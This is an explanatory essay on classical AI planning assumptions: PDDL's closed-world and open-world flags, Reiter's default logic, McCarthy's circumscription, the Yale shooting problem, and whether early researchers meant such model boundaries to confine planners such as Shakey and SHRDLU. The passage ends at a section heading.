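In 1998 a committee chaired by Drew McDermott wrote the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) for a planning competition, so that researchers could compare planners on the same problems. It became the standard language for AI planning. *PDDL*, the manual (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), contains both defaults. Any predicate that the initial conditions do not explicitly make true is false, and any predicate that an action's effects do not mention keeps its truth value. PDDL has no separate delete list, so the modeller deletes an atom by writing "not" in front of it among the effects.

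The manual also lets a problem description begin with flags that declare which language features it requires, and a planner can skip problems with features it does not support. One flag, :open-world, turns off the closed-world assumption, so that an atom not known to be true "is not necessarily assumed false". No flag turns off the rule that predicates an action does not mention keep their truth values.

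The manual's example shows what the flag could change. A briefcase, a dictionary and a paycheck are at home, and the paycheck is in the briefcase. The goal is to get the briefcase and the dictionary to the office and keep the paycheck at home. Moving the briefcase moves everything in it, so the plan is to take out the paycheck, put in the dictionary and move the briefcase to the office.

Suppose the modeller forgets to record that the paycheck is in the briefcase. Under the closed-world assumption, the planner treats the paycheck as not being there, so the plan can leave out the first step, taking the paycheck out. Under the STRIPS assumption, the paycheck then stays at home in the model, while the robot actually carries it to the office. With :open-world, the planner could not prove that, without that step, the paycheck would stay at home. It could still find a plan that works in either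 case by taking the paycheck out first, because the manual allows this action whether or not the paycheck is inside.

A related flag, :true-negation, tells the planner to treat "not" as in ordinary logic rather than as failure to prove. It includes :open-world. Suppose that, under this flag, P and Q together imply R, and an action makes R false while P and Q are both true. The committee did not settle which of the two then becomes false, and the manual warns that for problems of this kind "the management takes no responsibility for the outcome".

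Two years later, *Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition* (Bacchus, 2000) dropped the open-world flag and kept only three flags, for STRIPS-style actions, a richer kind of action, and object types. In 1998 the initial conditions could include negative facts, which a modeller needs in an open world to distinguish what is false from what is unknown. The 2000 version allows only positive atoms because, according to a footnote, the closed-world assumption makes all other atoms false. It also requires the problem to list all its objects, whereas the 1998 manual let the modeller leave out some declarations if the initial conditions made the object's type clear.

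According to *PDDL papers*, a list kept by ICAPS, the main planning conference, Bacchus left out many features that nobody had used in 1998, including safety constraints. All further extensions build on his subset rather than on the original language. Several of the missing features returned in some form, including numbers in the 2002 version and derived predicates in the 2004 one. None of the extensions on the list, which runs to 2008, brings back :open-world.

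Those extensions relaxed all three simplifications that Fikes and Nilsson had listed in 1993. Actions could now take time and overlap, and facts could change by themselves at set times. But the modeller has to write each outside change and its time into the problem, and anything left out still does not happen.

In *PDDL2.1*, the paper that introduced the 2002 version of PDDL, Fox and Long guaranteed that every problem in common use would remain valid, which left little room for changing what a missing atom means. They note that the initial state needs an "exhaustive listing" of everything that holds, even for relations that are obviously symmetric. In their example, a truck in Rome has to reach Paris and has enough fuel for only one journey. The problem lists a direct road and a route through Berlin. Without the entry for the direct road, the truck would run out of fuel in Berlin and the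 problem would have no solution. One circulating version of the paper misspells the predicate in that entry as "acessible", an error that a syntax checker can catch, though it cannot detect that an entry is missing.

Green and Dolejsi's reference guide to the language still lists :open-world in *Requirements (PDDL 1.2)*, but rates its support "Poor/None" and its usage "Rare/None". They add that planners that offer an open world often make it a setting for running the planner, not part of the problem description. Even planners built for incomplete information usually allow for unknown facts but not unknown objects. In *Proper Open World Automated Planning*, Soutchanski (2026) points out that conformant planning, which looks for plans that work whatever the unknown facts are, still assumes domain closure.

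## Default rules and circumscription: closure that new facts can undo

PDDL's open-world flag applied to a whole problem, but two methods developed around 1980 are more selective. Reiter's default rules let a modeller state each assumption separately, together with the condition for making it. Circumscription, proposed by the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy, lets the modeller pick a property and assume that as few things as possible have it. With either method, a program gives up an assumption when a new fact rules it out. Researchers hoped that both would also solve the frame problem, but in 1986 the Yale shooting problem, an example about a loaded gun, showed that this was harder than they had expected.

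### Why classical logic never withdraws a conclusion

In classical logic, adding facts never removes a conclusion, a property called monotonicity. Each sentence in a proof is a premise, an axiom, or something that follows from earlier sentences. As McCarthy (1980) explains in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, a proof from some set of facts is therefore still a proof after more facts are added. The philosopher Mott notes in *Default non-monotonic logic* that this is true even if the new fact contradicts the conclusion. If a database implies that the box is in room A, and someone adds that it is not, the database still implies that the box is in room A.

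This makes it difficult to state a rule that has exceptions. In Reiter's example, "all birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" contradict each other as soon as there is a penguin. We could instead write that all birds fly except penguins, ostriches, fledglings and so on, but nobody could be sure of finishing the list. A program would also have to prove that Tweety is not a penguin, not an ostrich and not a fledgling before concluding that Tweety flies, and often all it has is the fact that Tweety is a bird.

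Nonmonotonic reasoning lets the program conclude that Tweety flies and change its answer later. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979) described such conclusions as beliefs that may well be modified or rejected because of later observations.

### Default rules and extensions

A default rule has the form

α : β / γ

where α is the prerequisite, β the justification and γ the conclusion. The program may conclude γ if it believes α and if β is consistent with everything it believes. The rule for birds is

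bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

Under this rule, if *x* is a bird and nothing rules out that *x* flies, we conclude that *x* flies. The justification and the conclusion are the same here, as in most examples.

The definition looks circular. Whether β is consistent with the program's beliefs depends on all the conclusions the program will draw, including those from defaults. Reiter solved this by defining which final sets of beliefs are acceptable, which he called extensions. To test a candidate set E, we first discard every default that has a justification whose negation is in E. We then start from the facts and add everything that follows from them by logic or by the remaining defaults. If the result is exactly E, then E is an extension. *Reiter's logic for default reasoning*, a page from the University of Groningen, writes this condition as E = G(E), where G is this procedure.

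Suppose the only fact is that Tweety is a bird. Let E contain this fact, the statement that Tweety flies, and everything that follows from the two. E does not contain "Tweety does not fly", so the default remains available and the procedure returns E. If we leave "Tweety flies" out of the candidate set, the default still adds it, so the result differs from the candidate. E is therefore the only extension, and Tweety flies in it.

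Suppose the database also contains the rule that penguins do not fly, and we then learn that Tweety is a penguin. The facts now imply that Tweety does not fly, so every candidate set must contain that statement. The default therefore no longer applies, even though nobody has edited it. The same would happen with any other flightless species, including one the modeller had never heard of when writing the default.

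The program also has to reconsider whatever it built on the withdrawn conclusion. Reiter describes a travel program that, lacking other information, assumes a customer is starting from Palo Alto and plans a whole trip from there. If the customer is actually starting from Los Angeles, the program has to redo the first leg and perhaps the last, but it can keep the rest. It can tell which parts to redo only if it has recorded the defaults that each conclusion depends on. The lists that Fikes and Nilsson attached to derived statements in STRIPS served a similar purpose.

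Both of the older assumptions can be written as defaults. The closed-world assumption becomes a default for each atom, with no prerequisite:

: ¬P(c) / ¬P(c)

The STRIPS assumption becomes what Lifschitz (2012), in *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem*, calls the frame default. In the notation of the situation calculus, it is

F(x, s) : F(x, do(a, s)) / F(x, do(a, s))

### Is Nixon a pacifist?

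Defaults can conflict. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican:

- quaker(x) : pacifist(x) / pacifist(x)
- republican(x) : ¬pacifist(x) / ¬pacifist(x)

If a candidate set contains "Nixon is a pacifist", only the Quaker default applies, and the procedure gives back the same set. The same happens with "Nixon is not a pacifist" and the Republican default. A set that contains neither statement fails the test, because both defaults then apply and their conclusions contradict each other. So there are two extensions, one containing each statement.

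Writing the closed-world assumption as defaults removes the contradiction it produced with "Pa or Pb", but this example also has two extensions. One contains ¬Pa and therefore Pb, and the other contains ¬Pb and therefore Pa, so the program has two incompatible answers.

In 1978, before he had worked out the theory of extensions, Reiter called it "clearly unacceptable" for conclusions to depend on the order in which a program applies its defaults. He later believed that a program should select one extension and reason within it until new information forces it to switch to another. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, found this appealing but impractical, since no procedure can isolate a single extension. They therefore accepted only conclusions that appear in every extension, which leaves the question about Nixon open.

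This choice affects what a planner does. Suppose office doors are normally unlocked, doors with keypads are normally locked, and the door between rooms A and B is an office door with a keypad. A planner that selects the extension in which the door is unlocked will send the robot and its box through it. A planner that accepts only what every extension contains cannot conclude that the door is unlocked, so it will send them through the corridor.

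### Circumscription: as few as the facts allow

Circumscription, like Minker's generalized closed-world assumption, relies on minimal models (in the logician's sense of "model"), but it minimizes only a chosen property P. A model is minimal in P if we cannot take P away from any of the things that have it and still have a model, while keeping the objects and certain chosen predicates fixed. Circumscribing P means accepting whatever is true in all the minimal models.

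The same idea can be written as a formula, which Mott gives in this form:

A(P, Q) ∧ ∀p ∀q [ A(p, q) ∧ ∀x (p(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → p(x)) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- A(P, Q) is a single sentence that contains all the known facts and mentions the predicates P and Q;
- P is the predicate we want to minimize, and Q is a predicate that we allow to change if this helps to make P smaller;
- p and q are variables that stand for any properties at all, and A(p, q) is the same sentence with p in place of P and q in place of Q;
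- *x* is a variable for objects, ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

The formula requires that the facts be true and that they would not stay true if a smaller property replaced P. If the facts also hold with some property p in place of P, and everything with p has P, then everything with P must have p. The formula is second-order because its variables p and q range over properties, while first-order logic has variables only for objects.

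McCarthy (1980), in *The Formalism of Circumscription*, starts with three blocks, but two are enough to show how to use the formula. Let the facts be Block(a) ∧ Block(b), and let Block be the predicate to minimize. We don't need a Q. The formula holds for every p, so we can choose p(x) to mean "*x* is *a* or *x* is *b*".

1. A(p) now says that *a* is *a* or *b*, and that *b* is *a* or *b*. Both are trivially true.
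2. ∀x (p(x) → Block(x)) says that *a* and *b* are blocks, which we know from the facts.
3. Both conditions hold, so the formula gives us ∀x (Block(x) → x = a ∨ x = b). There are no blocks except *a* and *b*.

If someone adds Block(c), then A(p) also requires *c* to be *a* or *b*. The facts don't guarantee this, so step 1 fails and the conclusion no longer follows.

The result is domain closure for blocks only, since there may still be any number of tables and vases. A planner whose goal is to have every box in room B could circumscribe "box" and conclude that it knows about every box. That conclusion would no longer follow if another box were reported.

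Circumscription also handles "Block(a) or Block(b)". If we choose "*x* is *a*" for p, the formula implies that if *a* is a block, it is the only one. Choosing "*x* is *b*" gives the same result for *b*. Since at least one of them is a block, either *a* is the only block or *b* is. So if *a* and *b* are different things, they are not both blocks, which does not follow from Minker's generalized closed-world assumption.

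### A bridge, a helicopter and a leaking boat

McCarthy (1980) explained the purpose of circumscription with the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowing boat that holds two people. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat them. The task is to find a way to get everyone across safely.

Saul Amarel had represented each state of the puzzle with three digits for the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. In one solution, a missionary and a cannibal row over first, leaving 220. The missionary then brings the boat back, which gives 321, and after eleven crossings everyone is on the other side.

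McCarthy asks us to imagine giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When we object that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, the solver replies, correctly, that it doesn't rule one out. We exclude bridges, and he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two people row. When we give up and tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might have a leak or no oars. After we rule out those problems, he suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

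A bridge would make the puzzle trivial and a leak might make it impossible, but either way the solver has added something that is not in the puzzle. We could rule out both by stating that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it. McCarthy thought this would be cheating, because people understand the puzzle without any such statement.

Circumscription excludes the bridge and the helicopter because neither the puzzle nor common knowledge requires them to exist, so a minimal model contains neither. But the puzzle does not mention oars either, so minimizing objects might seem to remove them too and leave the boat useless.

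McCarthy avoided this by minimizing obstacles as well. He took it to be common knowledge that a boat can be used to cross a river unless something, such as a leak or a lack of oars, prevents it. If the facts do not imply that an obstacle exists, a minimal model contains none, and the missionaries can use the boat. This requires the language to treat "something wrong with the boat" as a thing that can exist and be counted. McCarthy acknowledged that some philosophers would be reluctant to accept such things, but he challenged anyone who wanted to avoid them to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" in a formal language.

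Suppose somebody now adds that there is a bridge a mile upstream and that the boat has a leak. Neither fact contradicts the puzzle. Every minimal model now includes a bridge, so we can no longer conclude that there is none. We also can no longer conclude that the boat works. Amarel's three digits, by contrast, cannot represent a bridge, so a program that used them could not accept the new fact until a person had redesigned its states.

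Naming obstacles in general also helps with things the model has no word for. Suppose our robot can push a box into a doorway unless something prevents it. If it receives a report that something does, it can drop its plan to use the doorway, even if its model has no predicate for whatever is there. This would not save the vase, which breaks without preventing the push.

Some of McCarthy's colleagues suggested saying instead that a bridge is improbable. He replied that nobody could assign a probability to the situation in the puzzle, and that people think of the normal case before they have listed the other possibilities. Circumscription needs no such list, but it cannot weigh evidence, so it cannot express that a bridge is unlikely yet worth looking for. Although the absence of a bridge may be taken for granted in a puzzle, McCarthy regarded it as only a hypothesis at a real river. He suggested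 that a program could make a plan using circumscription and then either carry it out at once or look for further facts that might change it.

### One predicate for every kind of exception

*Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy 1984, a draft of a paper that appeared in 1986) uses a single predicate, *ab*, for everything abnormal, which avoids the work of writing a separate account of obstacles for boats, birds and doors. Since everything is abnormal in some way, *ab* applies to particular aspects of a thing. Otherwise a bird that could not fly would also count as abnormal in its feathers.

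His example has five axioms:

1. Unless a thing is abnormal in aspect 1, it does not fly.
2. Every bird is abnormal in aspect 1.
3. Unless a bird is abnormal in aspect 2, it flies.
4. Every ostrich is abnormal in aspect 2.
5. Unless an ostrich is abnormal in aspect 3, it does not fly.

We circumscribe *ab*, let "flies" vary, and keep "bird" and "ostrich" fixed. The axioms force every bird to be abnormal in aspect 1 and every ostrich in aspect 2. They force no other abnormality, so a minimal model contains no others. The things that fly are therefore exactly the birds that are not ostriches. If we later hear of an ostrich that can fly, axiom 5 allows for it, because that ostrich may be abnormal in aspect 3.

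McCarthy tried this with EKL, an interactive proof checker. The proof took 27 steps, and near the beginning he had to enter the answer by defining which things were abnormal and which could fly. The program then checked his answer. He concluded that the reasoning would have to become "much more automatic" before anyone could use the method in practice. Hanks and McDermott likewise complained that one had to know the conclusion before using circumscription to derive it.

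The modeller must also decide which predicates may vary, and a bad choice has strange results. In McCarthy's full set of axioms, which also covers penguins and canaries, every bird adds an abnormality. If "bird" and the names of the species can all vary, abnormality is lowest when there are no birds at all. McCarthy proposed recording the right choice in a separate "policy" database, but he found this solution somewhat unsatisfactory.

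Conflicting rules cause less trouble. If we rewrite the rules about Quakers and Republicans using *ab*, Nixon must be abnormal either as a Quaker or as a Republican, and we can conclude neither that he is a pacifist nor that he is not. In *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), which comments on an earlier report by Hanks and McDermott, McCarthy wrote that circumscription should do exactly this, settling the questions it can and leaving the rest open. If Republicans are also normally conservative, for example, we can still conclude that Nixon is conservative.

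### The Yale shooting problem

The predicate *ab* seemed to offer a simple solution to the frame problem. Instead of writing hundreds of frame axioms, the modeller could write that every fact stays true through every event unless something is abnormal, and then circumscribe *ab*. Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, tested this idea on a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. They used four axioms:

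1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and the shooting is abnormal with respect to the person's being alive.
4. If a fact is true before an event, and the event is not abnormal with respect to that fact, the fact is true afterwards.

No axiom mentions waiting. It should therefore leave everything as it was, and the person should die.

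At least one abnormality must occur. The gun is loaded after the loading. If waiting is normal, the gun is still loaded when the shot is fired, and by axiom 3 the shooting is abnormal. To avoid that abnormality, the gun must stop being loaded during the wait, which is an abnormality too. Each of these two possibilities gives a complete history:

| After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The only abnormality |
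|---|---|---|---|
| alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | shooting ends "alive" |
| alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | waiting ends "loaded" |

We expect the history in which the person dies. We get it by starting at the beginning and assuming at each step that events are as normal as possible. Loading does not kill anyone, waiting changes nothing, and we accept an abnormality only after that, when axiom 3 requires one.

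We get the other history by starting at the end and assuming that the shooting is normal. Then, by axiom 3, the gun was not loaded when it was fired. But it was loaded before the wait, so by axiom 4 the wait must have been abnormal. Everything else can be normal, and the person survives.

Both histories satisfy all four axioms. Each has a single abnormality, and removing it would violate an axiom, so both are minimal models. Hanks and McDermott showed that there are no others. Under circumscription, a conclusion follows only if it is true in both, so we can conclude only that the person is alive or dead at the end of the story.

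The same thing happens with default rules. If we replace the circumscription with a default that assumes each event to be normal with respect to each fact, the resulting theory has two extensions that match the two histories. Hanks and McDermott obtained the same result with a third nonmonotonic logic, which McDermott had helped to develop. They had not expected this, because the theory contains just one kind of default. The conflict is between applications of the same rule at two different times, rather than between two rules as in the Nixon example.

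Mott called a gun that unloads itself "the very sort of idiot outcome" that circumscription was supposed to rule out. McCarthy's inventive solver might well have suggested this outcome if asked about the shooting.

Lifschitz (1987) explains in *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)* that McCarthy's own axioms for a robot that moves blocks had a similar flaw. Suppose the robot tries to put block A on block B and then B on A. The first move should succeed, and the second should fail because A is already on top of B. But the axioms also have a minimal model in which the first move fails for no stated reason and the second succeeds. A planner using these axioms could not tell which block would end up on top.

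STRIPS does not have this problem. It works out each new state from the one before, so it keeps "loaded" through the wait because nothing deletes it, and it never revises that state to make a later one more normal. Mott found that a Prolog version of the story also gives the expected answer, although he could not say exactly why. One reason is that the unwanted history depends on using axiom 3 backwards, to infer from the person's survival that the gun was not loaded, whereas a Prolog rule only allows inference from its conditions to its conclusion.

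### Minimizing causes instead of changes

One possible repair is to minimize abnormalities in chronological order, so that any that must occur do so as late as possible. The gun then stays loaded during the wait, because the wait comes before the shot. Yoav Shoham developed a logic that does this, and Lifschitz's *Pointwise Circumscription* generalized circumscription so that a modeller can specify which points to minimize first.

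Hanks and McDermott accepted that this gives the right answer to their story, but objected that circumscription was meant to be a simple method that worked for any subject. Now somebody had to decide which histories were reasonable and write a special formula to select them, so the real theory was in that decision. They also noted that preferring late changes is not always sensible. If several years pass between the loading and the shot, it is reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded.

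McCarthy was surprised that they drew such pessimistic conclusions about logic from so little evidence. He suggested in his notes that ordinary circumscription might work if the axioms treated causes as things in their own right, and Lifschitz showed how to do this in 1987. (Brian Haugh found a similar solution independently.) Lifschitz's axioms list what each action causes and what it requires:

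- loading causes the gun to be loaded;
- shooting causes the gun not to be loaded;
- shooting causes the person not to be alive;
- shooting succeeds only if the gun is loaded.

Two general laws complete the theory. If an action succeeds, whatever it causes comes true, and anything it does not affect stays the same. We then circumscribe "causes" and "is a precondition of" instead of *ab*. In the minimal models, the only causes are the three listed. Waiting causes nothing, so the gun is still loaded when it is fired, and the person dies.

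This works because the list of causes does not refer to particular times. In the original axioms, we could remove an abnormality at the shooting by adding one at the wait. Here, removing a cause removes it at every moment, so we cannot make that exchange.

The main drawback is that the modeller has to list every effect of every action, including indirect ones. In Lifschitz's blocks example, the axioms already state that a block cannot be in two places at once and that moving a block puts it in its new place. He still needs a separate axiom stating that the block is no longer in its old place. He writes that his method does not solve the ramification problem, the problem of working out an action's indirect effects from its direct ones. If a push also breaks a vase, the modeller has to include that effect, as in a STRIPS delete list or a successor state axiom.

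A surprise is also harder to accommodate. If we observe that the gun was not loaded after the wait, the theory cannot record that something unusual happened on this one occasion. It can explain the observation only with a general law, such as that waiting always unloads guns, or that loading has a precondition that was not met.

The frame default proved useful despite the Yale shooting problem. According to Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, it remained "untested and suspect" for years, until advances in logic programming and in programs that solve large logical puzzles made it a basis for important applications. One was the RCS/USA Advisor of 2001, a program for the Space Shuttle, which contains a rule that a wire keeps its value from one moment to the next unless there is evidence that it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls the technical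 frame problem "more-or-less solved".

### What each method assumes and what withdraws it

The STRIPS assumption is the most rigid of the four methods. In STRIPS and PDDL, withdrawing it requires changing the action's description, whereas adding a fact is enough in the other methods.

| Method | What it assumes absent | What withdraws the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-world assumption | any positive fact that cannot be derived | a new fact or rule from which the missing fact follows |
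| STRIPS assumption | any change that the action's description does not list | a new entry in the description; if written as a default, any evidence of the change |
| Default rule | any exception to the rule | a fact that contradicts the rule's justification |
| Circumscription | anything with the minimized property beyond what the facts require | a fact that requires another such thing to exist |

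## Whether these assumptions were meant to confine planners

With default rules and circumscription, a program drops an assumption as soon as it receives information that contradicts it. Such assumptions would be a poor way to confine a program, which suggests that Reiter and McCarthy did not intend them to. But the STRIPS assumption is harder to withdraw, and how a method behaves is only indirect evidence of what its designers wanted. The reasons they gave in print and what they did when a limit got in their way are better evidence.

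### Three tests for deliberate confinement

Suppose two factories each have a delivery robot, and neither robot's map shows the paint store. In one factory, the surveyor ran out of time before reaching it. In the other, the owner left it out because she does not want a robot near the solvents. The maps look alike, and both robots will plan routes that avoid the paint store. Three questions bring out the difference:

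- Did somebody choose the limit to keep the planner from considering or affecting something? The owner did, and the surveyor did not.
- Do the people in charge keep the limit when removing it would improve performance? If a route through the paint store would halve every journey, the surveyor will add it to the map and the owner will not.
- Does the limit hold when the planner meets evidence of what lies outside it? If the robot's camera shows an open door to the paint store, the surveyor would want the robot to use it, and the owner would want the robot to stay out.

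Only the question about purpose defines deliberate confinement. The other two help because people do not always write down their reasons, and what they later do with a limit may not fit the reason they gave.

However, evidence that a limit holds does not show that anybody intended it. A robot with no camera will also stay out of the paint store when the door is open, because it cannot see the door, whether or not anybody wanted it kept out.

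### The reasons they gave

Reiter justified the closed-world assumption by the large number of negative facts. In 1977, Reiter wrote that listing them all "may well be unfeasible", and a year later called their number the "one very good reason" for treating a flight schedule as complete.

His other example was a small scene of blocks and pyramids on a table. A program can answer questions about it using only five facts about what supports what, without eight negative facts and seven negative rules, such as the rule that nothing supports itself.

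Reiter still wanted to keep the negative rules for checking new information. In his scene, block C2 supports block C3. If someone then enters that C3 supports C2, the program needs the rule that two blocks cannot support each other to catch the mistake. So he expected people to keep adding facts, and the check he described would reject a new fact only if it contradicted the others.

He was also willing to drop the assumption wherever the modeller's knowledge had gaps. This makes sense if the purpose was to get correct answers with little effort. Someone who had adopted the assumption to restrain a program would have no reason to drop it because they lacked information about a flight.

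Many researchers seem to have used the assumption without thinking about it. Reiter remarked that it was "not generally recognized" that many programs for understanding language had default assumptions built into their code. Researchers who did not notice an assumption are unlikely to have chosen it as a deliberate limit.

Fikes and Nilsson explained in 1993 how they arrived at the STRIPS assumption. Cordell Green's work at their institute had made them aware of how hard it is to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged. Default logic and circumscription did not exist yet. They were frustrated and had "the pragmatic objective of developing an effective plan generator", so they turned to representations they described as ad hoc.

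They were recalling their motives after more than twenty years and may have simplified them, but the program that monitored Shakey's plans, which Fikes described in 1971, supports their account. For each point in a plan, it worked out a "kernel", the set of statements that must be true there for the rest of the plan to succeed. After each action, it checked the kernels from last to first, beginning with the goal, and continued the plan from the first one it found to be true.

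Take the plan of pushing a box from room A into the doorway and then into room B. Leaving aside the links between places, the last kernel is that the box is in B, the one before it is that robot and box are in the doorway, and the earliest is that both are in A. What the monitor does after the first push depends on what has happened:

- If both are in the doorway, as planned, it goes on to the second push.
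- If the wheels slipped and both are still in A, it repeats the first push.
- If a colleague has carried the box into B, it stops, because the goal is already true.
- If someone has moved both into the corridor, no kernel is true, and it calls for a new plan.

Earlier work on problem solving had mostly dealt with chess, puzzles and theorem proving, where researchers could assume that actions had the results their models described. Fikes and Nilsson wrote that they had to consider unexpected results because they were working with an actual robot.

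The monitor could respond only to evidence that the model could express. Shakey's vision programs recognised boxes, doorways and the corners of rooms, so they would not have recognised a vase in the doorway. Here the limit did hold against evidence, but because Shakey could not recognise that evidence, just as a robot without a camera cannot see an open door.

Researchers had other ways to specify what a planner should avoid. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed explicit safety constraints for planners in 1994, and the 1998 version of PDDL included both safety constraints and the closed-world assumption. The PDDL committee would have had little need for safety constraints if it had thought that leaving things out of the model would keep a planner safe.

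### A puzzle and a real river

McCarthy distinguished between a boundary we should accept and one we should be ready to look beyond. *Missionaries and Cannibals* describes circumscription as "a rule of inference" for someone solving a puzzle and "a rule of conjecture" for someone at a real river, who can only guess there is no bridge.

McCarthy had drawn this contrast some years earlier, in a note called *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (1972). He wrote that a man might be given the problem by a group of missionaries at a river, or might read it in a puzzle. At the river he would be inclined to ask whether there was a bridge, but with the puzzle he would rule out that question as not in the spirit of the thing. McCarthy noticed a similar difference in how we treat the people. In a puzzle we can move missionaries and cannibals about like chessmen, but if we met them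 in the jungle we might have to consider what they wanted.

A planner that controls a robot is in the same position as the man at the river. On McCarthy's account, it should treat the boundary of its model as a guess and revise it if a bridge is reported. He described this readiness to withdraw a conclusion as "just what we want for this kind of problem". He had rejected writing a firmer boundary into the problem itself, which he considered cheating.

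The man reading the puzzle is a harder case, because the convention he follows does keep him from considering a bridge, which would make the puzzle easy. If he suggests one, the puzzle-setter will insist on the boat. Of all the boundaries in this early work, this one comes closest to deliberate confinement.

In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, the assumption lets the setter ask a question with a definite answer without listing every bridge, helicopter and winged horse that is absent, and the solver agrees to read the text that way. Its purpose is to make communication easier, not to prevent the missionaries from doing harm. The setter can change what is available at any time by adding a sentence about a bridge.

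### Timetables that are meant to be complete

Timetables are also closed by design. Reiter wrote that flight schedules "are designed to be used under the closed world assumption". If a passenger finds no direct flight from Vancouver to New York, the airline intends them to conclude that there isn't one and stop looking. So the people who compile the schedule mean to influence what its readers consider.

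But airlines do this to inform passengers. An airline that leaves an existing flight off its schedule loses customers and will want to correct the entry. Treating unlisted flights as nonexistent saves space, but it works only because both the airline and its passengers know the convention. A passenger who thought the schedule listed only examples would have to call about every pair of cities.

The same convention could be used to confine. Imagine that an airline runs a flight for its own staff and leaves it out of the public timetable so that nobody else will try to book it. Passengers who assume that the timetable is complete will not ask about the flight. The airline will keep the omission even if a few passengers would have had a shorter journey. The rule for reading the timetable is the same as before, and the intention to confine lies in this one omission. We therefore cannot tell from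 the rule whether a modeller left something out in order to hide it, and would have to ask why that particular thing was omitted.

In Reiter's flight examples, an entry is missing because there is no such flight or because nobody knows whether there is one, not because someone left it out to confine a planner.

### Micro-worlds

Researchers at MIT went further and designed whole worlds to be small. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) asked the US Defense Department's research agency to support work on "micro-worlds", which are highly simplified models of some subject. They compared a micro-world to "a fairyland" because almost every statement about it would be literally false of the real world.

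They explained its use with a story about an engineer studying a mechanical system. She first assumes that the parts are perfectly rigid, that there is no friction, and that the forces obey Hooke's law (the force from a spring is proportional to how far it is stretched). Her equations then imply that the system offers infinite resistance to disturbance at one frequency, which is absurd. But she has seen this absurdity before and knows that the real system probably has a resonance nearby. So she builds a second model, which includes damping and coupling between the parts, and studies it near that frequency. This time she finds two finite resonances close together. She may later replace this model with one that includes nonlinear effects.

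The engineer chose her first assumptions, knowing they were false, because they gave her a problem she could solve. She dropped them after getting a result that could not be true, when a better model had become worth the trouble. If the assumptions had been meant to confine her, she would have had to keep them even then.

Minsky and Papert wanted many micro-worlds. They hoped for systems that would not need rebuilding whenever a problem changed slightly, and guessed that a powerful intelligence could manage in the real world with fewer than a million statements. In *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, the philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus (1998) recalled that people at the time were optimistic that they could duplicate human intelligence by building larger and larger worlds. On that plan, the limits of a micro-world reflected how far the work had progressed.

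The best-known micro-world was the setting of SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program, which discussed toy blocks with its user and moved them with a simulated arm. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) wrote that nobody can separate a person's use of language from the rest of what that person knows, but that it would have been "folly", at that point, to try to give a program all of that knowledge. He therefore picked "a tiny bit of the world to talk about" and gave the program detailed knowledge of it. He believed this narrow subject was what allowed him to study general questions about language.

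His sample conversation shows how the program treated information from outside its model. The program had no record of who owned anything. When the user said he owned the blue pyramid, it accepted this and later used what he had told it about ownership to answer questions. It replied that it did not know the word "steeple", so the user defined a steeple as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program then built one.

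Winograd's program did reject one statement from the user, that there had earlier been five blocks to the left of the box, and replied that there had been only four. The user was wrong, and the program had complete information about where the blocks were because the table existed only as a simulation that it controlled. Its information about ownership was incomplete, and on that subject it accepted what the user told it.

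The program's arm was a picture on a screen, so it could not have harmed a real table, whatever its model contained. To learn whether a closed model was meant to keep a machine from affecting real things, we have to look at a machine that could affect them.

### The rooms the researchers prepared for Shakey

Shakey could push real boxes through real doorways, but its designers controlled its surroundings closely. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's reports, describes the robot's first environment as "real, but contrived". The researchers built special rectangular blocks and wedges and painted each surface evenly in red, grey or white. They had first used black instead of red for contrast, but black reflected too little light for the robot's range-finder. They left the blocks unmarked and chose floor tiles with no markings that the camera could detect. Pale walls,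 a pale floor and evenly spaced overhead lights eliminated nearly all the shadows. The floor was about as bright as the walls, and the researchers put a dark moulding along the bottom of the walls.

The researchers deliberately kept a great deal out of the robot's environment, and every detail suited the equipment it used to see. The reports state that they wanted an environment simple enough for existing vision programs to be useful and complex enough to reveal those programs' weaknesses. They would have had no reason to look for weaknesses in this way if their aim had been to shelter the robot from a complicated world or to protect the world from the robot.

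Their longer-term aims suggest the same thing. In 1966 the project set out to enable a robot to "function independently in realistic environments". One of its ground rules was that the environment should be "large in extent", even if its contents were simple at first. *Research and Applications*, a later progress report to NASA by Raphael, Duda and colleagues, likewise describes a robot that carries out tasks autonomously "in a real laboratory environment".

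The robot's reach was limited in other ways too. It could roll only on nearly flat surfaces, and at first a cable connected it to the computer. Once they had the means, the researchers added radio links so that it could travel further from the computer room.

Shakey's hardware did have at least one limit that looks like deliberate confinement. Its camera could turn 180 degrees to either side, and a switch at each end stopped the rotation and signalled an emergency circuit. The emergency circuit described in Nilsson's collection shows that the engineers did not want the camera to exceed this limit. The switches worked regardless of what was in the planner's model, and would have stopped the camera even if turning further had been the quickest way to bring a box into view.

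### Does it matter what anybody intended?

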